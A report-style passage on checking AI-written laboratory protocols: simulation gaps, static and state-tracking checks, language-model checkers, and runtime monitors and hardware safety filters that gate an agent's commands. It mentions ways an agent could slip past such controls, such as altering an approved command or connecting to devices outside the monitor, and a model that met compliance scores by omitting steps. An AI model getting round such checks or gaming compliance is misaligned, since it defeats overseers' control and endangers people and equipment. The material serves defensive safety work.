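In the model, a packet arrives once the pump has pushed a fixed volume through the tube. Measurements from five packets put that volume at 3.92 millilitres for the reactor. At 0.78 millilitres per minute, a packet should take 3.92 ÷ 0.78 = 5.03 minutes, or about 302 seconds. If the pump pauses, the packet arrives later by the length of the pause.

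The team then tested the model on packets they had not used to set it up. All 12 measured transit times, which ranged from 5 to 10 minutes, were within 1.4 seconds of the prediction. In a test with a 45-second pause near the outlet, liquid was present at the outlet for 94.48 seconds, compared with a prediction of 94.60.

This accuracy came from measuring the actual tubes and predicting only timing. The tests used a single solvent with the lamp off, so no reaction was taking place. The model also assumes that the packet stays in one piece. During the chemistry experiments on the same platform, one packet broke up and another run failed while the agent was preparing it, and accurate timing predictions would not have revealed either problem in advance.

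### How well do simulated results carry over?

Few projects measure how far simulated results differ from real ones. *AI Simulation by Digital Twins* (2025), a survey of digital twins used to train and test AI systems, found that researchers pay little attention to whether results carry over to the real world. *Pipette* (2026), a simulator for wet-laboratory robots, covers 12 tasks but has not yet been tested on a real robot.

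*MATTERIX* is an exception, and it also models more of the laboratory than PRISM does. It represents liquids and powders as particles, and a separate component tracks conditions such as whether a heater is on, how hot a solution is and how far a reaction has gone.

The team tested several movements on real equipment. A robot picked up a beaker and placed it correctly in 9 of 12 trials. Two of the failures happened while picking up the beaker and one while placing it. The causes included errors in the camera's estimate of the beaker's position and size differences between real and virtual objects. Pouring worked in 9 of 10 trials.

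The simulation also raised one false alarm. The virtual table was the wrong size, so a virtual beaker fell off it. The real robot completed the pour. A false alarm does no damage, but a laboratory that gets many may start to ignore accurate warnings.

The simulated and real robots poured similar amounts on average, 61.3 and 59.6 millilitres, but the real amounts varied more, with a standard deviation of 7.9 millilitres compared with 4.4. This matters for safety because unusually large pours cause spills. If the receiving vessel had room for 70 millilitres and the amounts followed a normal distribution, about 2 in 100 simulated pours would overflow, compared with about 9 in 100 real ones.

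For chemistry, *MATTERIX* relies on reaction rates that the user supplies, so it can't predict a reaction that nobody expected. The simulated timing of a known reaction can also be wrong. Hydrogen peroxide darkened an iodide solution faster in the simulation than in the real beaker, so a protocol that used the simulated time to decide when to add the next reagent would have added it too early. The software also does not yet simulate gases in reactions, so it could not predict that a gas would build up pressure in a closed vessel.

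Finishing a robot's training on the real bench can narrow the gap. In *TwinBridge*, Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained robots on five laboratory tasks, including loading a tube into a centrifuge and attaching a pipette tip. They trained the control software in a digital twin, then on the real equipment for up to 25 minutes per task, during which a person could take over. Over the last ten attempts at each task, the robots succeeded without help in 49 of 50.

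A version that skipped practice in the twin succeeded 46 times out of 50, so the final difference was small. The twin mainly saved time, cutting the real practice the robot needed to reach an 80 percent success rate from 9.2 minutes to 3.9 for picking up a tube, and from 12.9 to 7.6 for removing a lid. Both versions also learned from a scoring system that Sun and colleagues had developed partly in the twin, so the comparison understates what simulation contributed. Both versions still failed at times on real equipment, which is acceptable with an empty plastic tube but not with a patient's only sample.

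The most direct measurement of the gap between simulation and reality comes from outside the laboratory. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) tested five control systems on a cheap 3D-printed arm and in a digital twin of it. The tasks involved moving household objects, such as placing a spool between a whistle and a roll of tape. One system was an agent in which the language model GPT-6.1 Sol wrote programs and a separate learned model did the grasping.

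The twin ranked the five systems in the same order as the real arm did, but it overestimated every system's success rate, by between 9 and 31 percentage points. These errors are dangerous because they make the systems look more reliable than they are. On the real arm, the language-model agent succeeded in 29 of 45 attempts, or 64 percent.

A laboratory could therefore use such a twin to choose between two agents, but should not trust its estimate of how often the better one will succeed. The exact figures probably don't apply to laboratory robots, which are more precise than a hobby arm and handle fewer kinds of objects. They also don't apply directly to a check like PRISM's, which tests whether a plate will hit a lid, not whether a gripper can hold an unfamiliar shape.

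Another paired test, *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026), had GPT-6 Astra control a simulated robot and a real one. The results were broadly similar, and the model never succeeded at the hardest level in either setting. On one task, handling an orange, it succeeded in two of three simulated trials and all three real ones. With only three trials per task, this difference could easily be due to chance.

A simulator that closely matches real results in one setup may not match them in another. Hickok cites a study that used 1,115 real trials to test SIMPLER, a simulator known for ranking robot control systems correctly. SIMPLER's ranking agreed only weakly with the results of those trials.

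## Can a protocol be checked without simulating it?

Many of the faults that PRISM's digital twin revealed are already visible in the protocol. For example, a program can detect from the protocol alone that a plate reaches the thermocycler before the command to open it. This kind of static check doesn't require anyone to measure the laboratory or build a twin. How many faults it finds depends on how much information it has about the equipment and the effects of earlier steps.

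### One faulty protocol, four kinds of check

Suppose a model writes this protocol for a plate whose wells each hold 100 microlitres:

1. The liquid handler adds 150 microlitres of buffer to an empty well.
2. The arm puts the plate into the plate reader, which is closed.
3. The reader opens.
4. The reader measures the plate.

The well would overflow, and the arm would then push the plate into a closed device.

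Format validation is the weakest check. It confirms that every command has the required fields and that each value has the right type, so it would reject a transfer with no destination. It accepts these four commands because each is complete.

A device-capability check compares each command with a description of what the device can do. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives such descriptions for 45 devices. The Hamilton STAR liquid handler can handle up to 1,000 microlitres, so 150 microlitres is well within its range. The main limits listed for plate readers cover the type of measurement, the plate format and the wavelength, but not whether the reader is open. This check, like the previous one, therefore misses both faults. The check in Argonne's control software combines these two levels, so it accepts a transfer into a closed thermocycler.

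Rules on quantities and order can catch both faults. One rule might forbid any transfer larger than the destination well's capacity. Another might require a command to open the reader before any plate goes in.

But a model can satisfy these rules without solving the problem. After an error message about the 150-microlitre transfer, it could split the transfer into two of 75 microlitres. Each is within the limit, but the well still overflows. The order rule has a similar gap. A protocol may open the reader, remove one plate, close the reader and then bring another plate. It passes because it contains an earlier "open" command, even though the reader is closed when the second plate arrives.

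Tracking the laboratory's state closes these gaps. The program keeps a list of facts, such as "the reader is closed" and "the well holds 75 microlitres", and goes through the protocol one command at a time. If *S* is the set of facts before a command, the program first confirms that *S* contains the command's preconditions. It then calculates the new set

*S*′ = (*S* − *R*) ∪ *A*,

where *R* contains the facts that the command makes false and *A* those that it makes true. Adding the second 75 microlitres would bring the well to 150, so the program rejects that command.

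| Check | 150 µl in one transfer | Two transfers of 75 µl | Reader opens after the plate arrives | Reader opens but closes again before the plate arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Device capability | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Rules on quantities and order | Caught | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| State tracking | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |

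ORGANA's planner uses the same kind of preconditions and effects to create a plan, while a state tracker uses them to check an existing plan. The state tracker's check is still static because the program only updates a list of facts and doesn't calculate movement, force or flow.

A tracker could also record each plate's position, its orientation and whether it is sealed. With suitable preconditions, it would catch two plates in one reader, a mismatched orientation or a seal left on before a measurement, all of which appeared in PRISM's files. It could not detect that the arm would hit a shelf, because the list contains no geometry. The tracker also needs a starting state. If nobody knows whether the reader is open, it is safest to treat it as closed and require a command to open it.

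### Returning the errors to the model

CLAIRify introduced the basic loop in 2023, in which a verifier checks the model's protocol and returns errors for the model to correct. It writes protocols in XDL, a structured chemical description language that a program can check more easily than prose. For example, if a step uses a vessel that isn't on the protocol's hardware list, a program can report the mismatch.

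*AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model may still produce a faulty file after several rounds of this loop, and that generating large files this way is expensive. In the *AutoLabs* system, the model instead writes short steps in a fixed format, such as adding a chemical or setting a temperature. Ordinary code then converts most of this into the much longer file that the machine needs. The code can't misspell a command, but if the model writes a wrong volume, the code will copy it into the file.

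### When the checker is a language model

AutoLabs, a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, prepares experiments for the Big Kahuna, an automated workstation that handles liquids and powders. A supervising agent divides the work among five others, which clarify the request, calculate amounts, arrange vials, add steps such as heating, and write the final list. The system checks that list before the user sees it.

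AutoLabs can check a protocol without simulating it in two ways. In a guided self-check, the model receives one question at a time. Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2025) list seven topics for these questions in their *AutoLabs* preprint: unnecessary steps, units, delays, plates, solvents, transfers and the labelling of additions. In an unguided self-check, a model looks for any mistake in the whole procedure and can revise it up to five times. Both checks depend on a language model's judgement. No program confirms that the steps stay within all the machine's limits, and Panapitiya and colleagues acknowledge that written instructions to the model can't guarantee this.

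The researchers tested 20 versions of the system on five experiments, running each version ten times and comparing the output with procedures written by experts. The simplest experiment was a set of eight calibration samples, and the hardest was a timed synthesis using two plates. To measure errors in the chemical amounts, they divided the root-mean-square error by the range of the correct amounts. If the correct amounts range from 0 to 1,000 microlitres, a score of 0.03 means a typical error of 30 microlitres.

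Guided checks made the list of steps more accurate, but unguided checks were better at correcting amounts. Compared with no self-check, unguided checks reduced the error in amounts by 37 percent for a single agent without a reasoning model and by more than half for every other type of agent. However, the unguided checks always used o3-mini, a model trained for multi-step reasoning, while some of the agents that wrote the protocols used the weaker GPT-4o. The improvement may come from the better model rather than the broader question. Unguided checks also added needless steps, usually by splitting one addition of water into several.

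One of the experiments shows why amounts are hard to check with simple limits. It used ethylene carbonate, supplied as a 1 percent solution. To reach 0.2 percent in a 500-microlitre sample, the vial needs 1 microlitre of ethylene carbonate, which means 100 microlitres of the solution. The models without reasoning treated the solution as pure. A model that does this would dispense 1 microlitre of solution, a hundredth of the right amount. That volume doesn't overflow the vial and looks reasonable by itself, so a checker has to account for the solution's concentration to find the mistake.

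A person reviewing a protocol can miss errors. An expert on the Big Kahuna worked with AutoLabs on all five experiments and improved most of the results, but overlooked missing stirring commands and caps assigned to the wrong plates. A simple rule could flag any heated plate with no stirring speed. When three data scientists and software engineers answered AutoLabs' questions on the simple and moderately difficult experiments, their answers made the protocols less accurate than when the system had to use its own judgement.

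Choi and colleagues use a separate model as the checker. In their system, one language model turns the written protocol into a structured list and separates the steps for a person from those for the machine. Fixed rules convert the machine's steps into commands. The checker then compares the original text, the list and the commands to find missing steps, wrong values and steps in the wrong order. If it finds an error, it describes the problem and the process starts again, for at most three attempts.

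They tested seven models as writers and three as checkers on 30 protocols for ELISA, a common method of detecting proteins with antibodies. Accuracy depended heavily on the checker. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the checker, the accuracy of two mid-sized writers, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick, rose from about 0.4 to between 0.7 and 0.8. With GPT-5 or Llama 4 Maverick, accuracy hardly changed for any writer, because these checkers approved faulty work too readily.

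GPT-5 wrote the best protocols in the test, with an accuracy of 0.998 before any correction, but it was poor at checking protocols. A laboratory therefore can't assume that a model that writes good protocols will also find faults in other models' work.

Choi and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that correction works when the feedback comes from a different model. Models that checked their own work gained almost nothing, so a different model may be necessary. But it isn't sufficient, because GPT-5 was also ineffective when it checked the Llama models.

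Even the best checker, Claude Sonnet 4.6, seems to have approved many faulty protocols. It eventually passed about 40 percent of the protocols written by GPT-4.1-nano, the weakest writer, but GPT-4.1-nano's average accuracy after correction was only about 0.13. If all the passed protocols had been correct, that average should have been around 0.4 or higher.

### Rules that the model cannot skip

An agent may have a good checking program and fail to use it. *BioProAgent* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes the agent's choice of whether to use the checker by adding a finite-state machine, a program that is always in one state from a fixed list and moves between states according to fixed rules.

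In BioProAgent, the states are stages of the work. The language model drafts a protocol, and a model given a separate prompt reviews the science. If the draft fails, the state machine sends it back for repair. If it passes, the language model writes the machine code, and a rule engine checks the code against the limits of 22 instruments. A failure in this check has the highest priority and always leads to repair. Code can go to the equipment only after it passes the check.

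The rule engine scores the code 1 for each test it passes and 0 for each test it fails, then multiplies the scores, so a single failure makes the product 0. This avoids the problem with F1 scores, which barely drop when the code contains one dangerous step.

Some of the published rules are simple ranges, such as 500 to 15,000 times gravity for a centrifuge. Others depend on what earlier steps did, so checking them requires a record of those steps. For example, an incubator may not shake an unsealed plate, and a source well must contain more than the volume the pipette will draw plus the liquid it can't reach. In one example, BioProAgent rejected a transfer into a plate that an earlier command had sealed, and moved the transfer before the sealing.

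The sample rules for liquid transfers would still miss the overflowing well in the faulty protocol above. They specify how much the source must hold, the range of volumes and the type of tip, but not the capacity of the destination. The complete registry may include a rule for this. If it doesn't, the state machine won't catch the error, since it can only enforce the rules it has.

A repair can also satisfy a rule but spoil the experiment. In another example, the model specified a spin at 25,000 times gravity, and BioProAgent reduced this to the centrifuge's limit of 15,000. That protects the centrifuge, but the weaker force may leave the material suspended in the liquid. It might be better to spin for longer, use a different centrifuge or ask the scientist.

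Liu and colleagues report a physical compliance score of 95.6 percent, compared with 21.0 percent for ReAct, a standard agent design that had the same tools but often didn't call the rule engine. Each file starts with a score of 1 and loses 0.2 for every critical violation and 0.05 for every warning, so the average is not the share of safe protocols. If 9 of the 41 test cases had one critical violation each and the rest had none, the average would be 1 − 0.2 × 9/41, or 0.956. Many warnings could produce the same average.

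Gemini 3 Flash, the model inside BioProAgent, did even better on this measure with plain prompting, scoring 99.6 percent. Liu and colleagues explain that it wrote cautious, simple code that left out much of the experiment. Plain prompting scored only 0.29 for parameter accuracy, compared with 0.61 for BioProAgent. Because a protocol can avoid breaking rules by leaving steps out, a compliance score is useful only alongside a measure of whether the protocol does what the scientist asked.

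The tests with planted errors are stronger evidence for the state machine. BioProAgent repaired 90 percent of 30 faulty pieces of code, and three standard agents repaired none. Liu and colleagues also required ReAct to continue until the rule engine approved its code, but ReAct got stuck in a loop every time, apparently because it could not handle the long, broken files. BioProAgent avoids this by giving the model short labels in place of the full data. But the rule engine that guided the repairs also graded them, so the 90 percent applies only to faults that the rules cover.

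### Repairing the protocol before translating it

LabCompiler starts earlier, with the scientist's written protocol. A perfect translation of a faulty protocol still produces a faulty experiment, so a language model first looks for mistakes and proposes the smallest change that would fix them. The system compares each repair with the original to make sure nothing else has changed. After 12 unsuccessful rounds, it marks the protocol as unresolved and doesn't automate it. If the evidence can't settle an ambiguity, it leaves the question for a person.

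LabCompiler then rewrites the protocol as steps that don't depend on any particular machine. A model first records each operation with its materials, quantities and links to earlier operations. Fixed rules then turn this record into a sequence built from 26 standard actions. For example, an instruction to add 100 microlitres of dye to every occupied well becomes 17 separate transfers if 17 wells are occupied. This makes the protocol easier to check, because every transfer has a definite source, destination and volume.

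LabCompiler next assigns groups of steps to suitable devices and the remaining steps to a person. It checks the resulting code against each device's limits and runs it in a simulator if one exists. Eight of the 45 devices, including both centrifuges, have no simulator. For these, LabCompiler only compares the command with a list of permitted commands and values.

Li and colleagues tested the repair stage on 2,000 protocols, each with one planted error, and on 259 protocols with real errors made by student teams in the synthetic biology competition iGEM. The full version of LabCompiler has a memory of lessons from 400 other corrected protocols. These are its average results, with the underlying model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for comparison:

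| | Type of planted error identified | Repair score, planted errors | Type of real error identified | Repair score, real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone | 50.8% | 35.9 | 43.6% | 39.5 |
| LabCompiler without memory | 66.9% | 46.9 | 54.4% | 45.8 |
| LabCompiler with memory | 77.6% | 54.0 | 76.8% | 55.5 |

A complete repair scores 100 and a partial repair scores 50. Two language models scored the repairs, and experts reviewed a sample. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both from 2026, averaged below 50 on the planted errors when they worked alone. Newer models have appeared since.

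For errors like the closed lid, the most relevant results are those for missing steps. With its memory, LabCompiler correctly identified 93.8 percent of missing-step errors, but its repair score for them was only 44.4. Recognising a missing step is evidently much easier than restoring the right one. This is a reason for a laboratory to stop and ask a person when a check finds a missing step, even if the model offers a repair.

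In the translation stage, 63.3 percent of the groups of steps that experts had marked for automation produced code that passed the device checks. The rest failed before reaching any equipment, which wastes time but does no damage. Code that passed wasn't always faithful to the experiment, and the faithfulness score was 53.8 out of 100.

### A second model or fixed rules?

A language model can find a problem that nobody anticipated, such as a protocol that treats a solution as a pure chemical. Fixed rules catch only the problems they were written for, but they give the same answer every time they check the same protocol, and a laboratory can test them on known faults before relying on them.

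A model checking a protocol may also miss the same problems as the model that wrote it, as when Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed its own PRISM protocol and overlooked the closed lids. Suppose 20 of 100 protocols contain an error and the checker finds 80 percent of errors. If its mistakes are independent of the writer's, four faulty protocols pass the check. If half the errors come from a misunderstanding that both models share, the checker misses all ten of these and two of the others, so 12 faulty protocols pass. Using a model from another company may reduce the overlap, but both models may have learned from similar protocols that never mention opening a lid.

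Rules can also miss errors, either because the people who wrote them overlooked something or because the input is wrong. AutoLabs has a reliable formula for the strength of a chemical solution, but in one experiment the agent entered "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia". The program worked as intended, but it used the wrong strength and so gave a wrong result.

A fixed rule should check for any fault that can break equipment and can be described exactly, such as a closed lid or an overfilled well. A language model can review the parts of a protocol that are hard to reduce to rules, such as whether the experimental controls make sense. Since a model can introduce a new fault while correcting an old one, the rules should run again after its last change. They can also run during execution, when the software has current information from the devices.

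### Which results come from real equipment?

Nearly all of these numbers come from comparing text or code with a reference, or from running code in a simulator. Liu and colleagues evaluated BioProAgent entirely in simulation, and Li and colleagues did no laboratory experiments with LabCompiler. In LabCompiler, a "verified" protocol is one that passed the system's own checks.

*Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the robot fully carried out two of the five AutoLabs experiments. The machine's software loaded the instruction files every time for the four simpler experiments and had occasional problems with the fifth. Loading mainly tests a file's format, so it is weak evidence that the vials would have contained the right amounts.

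Choi and colleagues ran two procedures on their robot. One dispensed 100 microlitres into selected wells. The other was a Bradford assay, which uses a dye to measure protein, on five batches of serum. Both worked, but the team reported only cases that had passed the checker at the first attempt. The demonstrations therefore provide no evidence that the correction loop can prevent a fault on real equipment.

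The Bradford assay also had a problem that checking the translation could not reveal. The robot followed the protocol correctly, but the serum samples were too dilute. The team calibrated the measurement with samples containing 5 to 25 micrograms of protein per millilitre, and all five serum samples measured between 2.2 and 4.5, below the calibrated range, where results are less reliable.

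## What can stop a harmful command during a run?

A check before a run has to assume what state the laboratory will be in, and that assumption may be out of date by the time the robot arm moves. A runtime monitor can instead compare each command with the devices' current readings. The monitor depends on those readings being correct, and someone has to decide in advance how it should stop equipment that is already moving, hot or full of liquid.

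### Checking each command as it goes out

Wattoo and colleagues built RABIT, the Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool, to catch mistakes like the one that broke the Hein Lab's glass doors. People write the laboratory's experiments as Python scripts, and RABIT intercepts every command that a script sends to a device. It works in a loop:

1. At the start, RABIT asks every device for its state, such as whether a door is open, and records the answers.
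2. When a command arrives, RABIT tests its preconditions. If any is false, it stops the experiment and alerts the user.
3. If the command moves an arm and a simulator is available, RABIT checks the path for collisions. Without a simulator, it checks only that nothing occupies the destination.
4. RABIT works out what state the devices should be in afterwards, then lets the command through.
5. It asks the devices for their state again. If they don't match the expected state, it stops the experiment and reports a malfunction.
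6. Otherwise, it records the new state and waits for the next command.

If a script leaves out the command to open the glass door, the record shows a closed door, so RABIT stops the arm before it moves. If the script includes the command but the door jams, the door's reported state (closed) doesn't match its expected state (open), and the experiment stops before the arm moves. A static check would pass the second script because it treats every command as successful.

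RABIT has 11 general rules and four for the Hein Lab. Under the general rules, an arm may not enter a device whose door is closed, and a door may not close while an arm is inside. An arm holding an object may not pick up another. A heater or stirrer may run only with a non-empty container inside, and never above its set limit. The Hein Lab's rules are more specific. For example, a container may go into the centrifuge only if it holds both a solid and a liquid, its stopper is on, and the red dot on the centrifuge faces north.

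Wattoo and colleagues took these rules from three months of recorded commands, the checks in existing scripts, and conversations with the laboratory's researchers. When the recorded commands conflicted with the researchers' advice, the advice took priority, because what people usually do may not be safe.

RABIT adds about 0.03 seconds (1.5 percent) to a command without the simulator and about 2 seconds with it, which more than doubles the time a command takes. Over 200 arm movements, the added delay totals 6 seconds without the simulator and nearly 7 minutes with it. Most of the delay comes from the simulator's graphical interface, which the team planned to bypass.

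### What RABIT caught and missed

Testing a monitor like this is risky because a fault in the monitor lets the accident happen. The team therefore started in simulation, then moved to a testbed with low-cost arms and mock devices before using the Hein Lab's real equipment. RABIT caught every violation the team set up to trigger a particular rule.

The collaborator who played an inexperienced programmer tested RABIT harder, making 16 potentially unsafe changes to the scripts. RABIT caught 8 at first, 12 after the team improved it, and 13 with the simulator. The later figures overstate RABIT's performance because the team had improved it in response to the same 16 changes. Wattoo and colleagues warn against treating any of these figures as a detection rate for real laboratories.

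The results look better when sorted by severity. Even without the simulator, the improved version caught all six changes that could have broken expensive equipment. It also caught four of the six that threatened walls, platforms or cheap objects, the one that threatened glassware, and one of the three that would have wasted chemicals. It raised no false alarms.

One of the accidents RABIT missed at first was a collision between two arms. The arms came from different manufacturers, and each used its own coordinate system. When the team converted both to a shared system, the calculated positions were off by 3 centimetres on average, so two arms that seemed to have a small gap between them could already be touching. The team gave up on the shared system, and RABIT instead lets one arm move only while the other is parked, or puts a virtual wall between them. Both methods prevent the collision,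 but the arms can no longer work together in the same space.

RABIT also failed to stop an arm from smashing a vial into the platform, because it had calculated the arm's reach without including the vial. The team corrected this. In another case, an arm silently ignored a move it could not make. If that move was a detour around an obstacle, the arm would go straight to the next position and hit the obstacle. RABIT caught this problem only when it used the simulator.

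To set up RABIT, a Hein Lab researcher spent about three hours describing the devices, and the team spent another four correcting the description. The researcher had typed a minus sign instead of a plus in one place, which put a location on the wrong side of the origin. A monitor with that error would protect the wrong part of the bench.

Wattoo and colleagues designed RABIT for scripts written by people and did not test it with a language model. It should also work on a model's commands, since a command to enter a closed device is the same whoever wrote it. But RABIT intercepts commands inside the scripts, so an agent that writes its own code might connect to a device in a way that RABIT doesn't cover. This is less of a concern when students use the laboratory's standard commands.

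### Tying permission to the exact command

A stronger arrangement gives the agent no direct connection to the equipment. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Duke University, where lasers control two ions (charged particles) trapped by an electric field. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 writes new control programs for the experiment, but it can send them only to a program called the safety filter, which forwards only commands that have an authorisation token.

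Each token is tied to the exact contents of one command. If the agent gets approval to set an output to 5 volts and then changes the number to 50, the token no longer matches and the equipment does not run the command.

The filter can issue a token automatically. It first screens the agent's script for types of code that the laboratory forbids. It then runs the script in a simulator that replaces the control hardware with software models and lists every operation the script would perform, including each frequency, voltage and pulse. The filter uses fixed rules to compare these operations with the operator's limits for each device, and blocks any script that exceeds a limit. If a script uses a device with no set limits, or the simulator can't evaluate it, the filter blocks the script and refers it to a person.

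A person can also issue a token, and some actions always require a person's token. These include using instruments outside the simulation and switching off the field that holds the ions, which would lose them all and force the team to load new ones. A person can allow a command to run several times and withdraw the permission later. The team kept the most hazardous equipment away from the agent. The filter rejects any script that operates the oxygen valve, and the oven that supplies the atoms isn't connected to the agent.

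The automatic route includes a simulated run, so it isn't strictly direct execution. But the simulator covers only the electronics. It can show that a voltage stays within its limit, but it can't show that the experiment makes physical sense. Such a simulator doesn't need to model the room or how atoms respond to light. It suits equipment that a wrong setting could damage, but it would not reveal that an arm is about to hit a shelf.

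The simulated run also follows only one path through a program. The real experiment counts photons, and a program could choose its next operation based on the count. In the simulation the count is always zero, so the run never checks the other paths. A program with ten yes-or-no measurements has up to 1,024 paths. The filter therefore tries to reject programs whose operations depend on a measurement during the run. This didn't interfere with the team's calibrations, which fix every operation in advance.

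An approval can also become outdated. The filter stores its approvals so that it doesn't have to simulate the same script again. If it approves a script that outputs 7 volts when the limit is 8, and the operator later lowers the limit to 5, the script can still run at 7 volts until the operator cancels the stored approval by hand.

On the real ions, the agent built a five-stage calibration procedure, with its commands passing through the filter. The team also connected the system to a separate experiment at the University of Maryland and ran it on the live control hardware, without ions. There the filter approved all 631 realistic calibration scripts, so it probably rejects fewer than 1 in 200 scripts of this kind by mistake. The filter stopped every direct attempt to exceed a configured limit in tests designed to get past it, but those tests also found gaps that the team has not yet closed.

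These tests give little evidence of how often the filter prevents damage in ordinary work. Wang and colleagues plan a long unattended run to collect that evidence. Their simulator doesn't reproduce every feature of the real device drivers, so a command could affect the hardware in a way the check doesn't show. The filter also enforces whatever limits the operator enters, including wrong ones.

Other physics laboratories have separated the agent from the equipment in similar ways. In *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (2026), the agent and the equipment are on different computers. A fixed program checks that no other job is waiting or running, that every number is within its range and that the request follows the safety rules. The agent can read the instrument drivers' code, but a person must approve any change to it. *Agent-Based Autonomous Calibration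 and Control of a Neutral-Atom Quantum Processor* (2026) also puts safety checks and fixed experiment programs between the agent and the hardware, and the agent needs explicit permission to develop new scripts.

### Limits built into the driver

Each of these laboratories built its own barrier. Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard is meant to supply part of such a barrier with every device, and it works with language models from any company. *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some instruments can't use the standard yet because they have no programming interface.

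The standard defines a common type of driver with simple commands such as "read" and "write". An agent might read a heater's temperature, then write a new target. Users can add information that is normally in a paper manual or a technician's memory, such as the weight of a robot arm. According to Anthropic, the driver turns this into a reference file for the agent that lists what the device can measure, what it can change and which safety limits apply.

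The limits apply even if the agent misreads that file. QuEra, which tried the standard early, reports that the hardware interface enforces the declared bounds, interlocks and emergency stops independently of the model. Universal Robots' *Testing Agentic Physical AI on UR Cobots* describes two layers of protection in a demonstration with four robot arms. The agent works within the bounds that each device declares, and the arm's own safety system can still override it. The declared bounds can stop the agent before the safety system has to act.

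In the test where Claude repeatedly switched on a laser diode, a driver limit of 10 milliamps, just below the diode's threshold, would have kept the laser off in every run. But it would also have made it impossible to measure the threshold accurately, and someone would have had to know roughly where the threshold was to choose the limit.

The Hein Lab found that a limit on one device can't prevent every accident that involves two devices. Commands also can't be sorted into safe and dangerous by whether they "read" or "write". *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* points out that taking a reading may use up material or expose a specimen. For instance, a microscope image may require light strong enough to bleach the sample.

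### Six faults at Carnegie Mellon

The main published safety test of the standard comes from the team at Carnegie Mellon, whose system combines a liquid handler, a plate reader, an arm and cameras. noze lists the six faults that the team created:

- a missing plate
- a rotated plate
- a plate reader that was already busy
- a disconnected camera
- a device that didn't respond
- an active emergency stop

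The system blocked all six before anything moved. A limit on a single device would miss problems like a rotated plate or a busy reader. But the team also wrote software to coordinate the devices, so it isn't clear how much the standard contributed to the result.

Six cases is also a very small sample. A system that missed four faults in ten would still block all six about 5 percent of the time. The evidence is weaker than this calculation suggests, because it treats the faults as a random sample of what goes wrong, when the team chose them.

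All six faults were present before the movement began, so none tested what happens when a plate slips halfway through a transfer or someone reaches into the arm's path. They were also problems with the laboratory's state, not mistakes in the agent's instructions. An instruction with a tenfold error in volume could still run if every plate were in place and every device responding.

Outsiders can't yet repeat the test on the same basis. noze found no published specification on 29 August 2026, two days after the research preview opened, and no public release had been reported by early December. Until Anthropic publishes one, outsiders can't easily tell what a driver must enforce to comply with the standard, or whether any of its rules cover several devices at once.

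### Cameras and other sensors

A monitor can't check a condition that no sensor measures. In one of RABIT's missed cases, the script left out the command to pick up a vial, and the experiment continued without one. RABIT's rules required the arm to be holding a vial before putting one down, but the gripper had no pressure sensor and no camera monitored it, so RABIT couldn't detect that the gripper was empty.

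A simple measurement is sometimes enough to stop a harmful command, such as the gripper width that Bai and colleagues' workflow checks before a transfer. Cameras can detect more types of failure, but their results depend heavily on what is in view.

Researchers have tested a camera monitor on a real OT-2 liquid handler, with five runs for each planted fault. It reliably caught missing pipette tips. When a vision-language model inspected every step, it also caught all five cases in which the pipette dispensed too little coloured dye. The monitor failed with transparent water because a camera at the front can't see the level well enough, though the software marked those results as uncertain. Many laboratory liquids are as clear as water. Having the model inspect every step cost about $10.33 per plate, compared with $1.63 when simpler checks came first and the model handled only the doubtful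 cases. Five runs are too few for a dependable error rate.

The monitor on Zeng and colleagues' blood-tube robot made very few mistakes, but only on a task it had been trained for. ORGANA's alarm comes too late to prevent the action that spoiled a result.

A sensor can also give a misleading answer while working properly. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, describes a synthesis that produced both the intended compound and an unexpected by-product with the same mass. The standard mass spectrometry test couldn't distinguish them, so the software treated the step as successful and continued to the next reactions, which produced a complex mixture. The remedy was to add nuclear magnetic resonance, a measurement that depends on a molecule's structure.

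Monitors can also raise too many false alarms. Suppose a run has 200 steps and two fail. A monitor that detects 95 percent of failures and wrongly flags 5 percent of good steps will produce about two correct alarms and ten false ones. The Berlinguette Lab, another laboratory at the University of British Columbia, told Wattoo and colleagues that it had stopped using safety sensors because of malfunctions and the risk of frequent false alarms.

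Responding in stages can reduce the disruption caused by false alarms. A doubtful camera image could lead to a second image or a weighing, while an open door in the arm's path should stop the arm at once. The extra check is useful only if nothing irreversible happens while the system waits for the result.

### When stopping is unsafe

RABIT stops the experiment as soon as it finds a problem, as the Hein Lab recommended. Wattoo and colleagues point out that stopping can itself be dangerous. If the arm stops while holding an open vessel of a volatile substance, a person may bump into the arm, and the vessel may keep releasing vapour.

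An emergency stop doesn't necessarily hold everything in place either. Agilent's *Emergency stops*, a guide to the BenchCel plate-handling robot, explains that the red button disables the motors but warns people to stay clear because the robot may keep moving until it hits an obstacle. Its recovery instructions begin with any labware the robot has dropped. A dropped plate of infectious samples could be worse than the collision the operator was trying to prevent.

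Some robots can also stop in a more controlled way. RobCo's *Safety Specifications (preliminary)* lists two options for its arms: cutting the power to the motors immediately, or bringing the arm to a controlled halt and cutting the power after 300 milliseconds. An arm that slows evenly from 25 centimetres per second over that time travels almost 4 centimetres. The controlled stop is probably better when the arm is carrying an open vessel through free space, but 4 centimetres may be too far if the arm is about to crush something.

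Standard Bots' *Safety* lists response times about a second longer for a stop sent from a tablet or web browser than for one wired to the robot's safety inputs, and network delays can change the figure. An arm moving at 25 centimetres per second would travel another 25 centimetres in that second. A language model that has to interpret a camera image before calling for a stop adds its own delay, so it shouldn't be the only means of stopping the arm before it hits a person's hand.

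A force limit needs no camera or network, but it usually acts only after the arm has started pressing on something. According to Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table*, the company's arms stop when they reach the force limit and then back off slightly. That movement isn't part of the safety function, so a laboratory shouldn't rely on it to free a trapped object.

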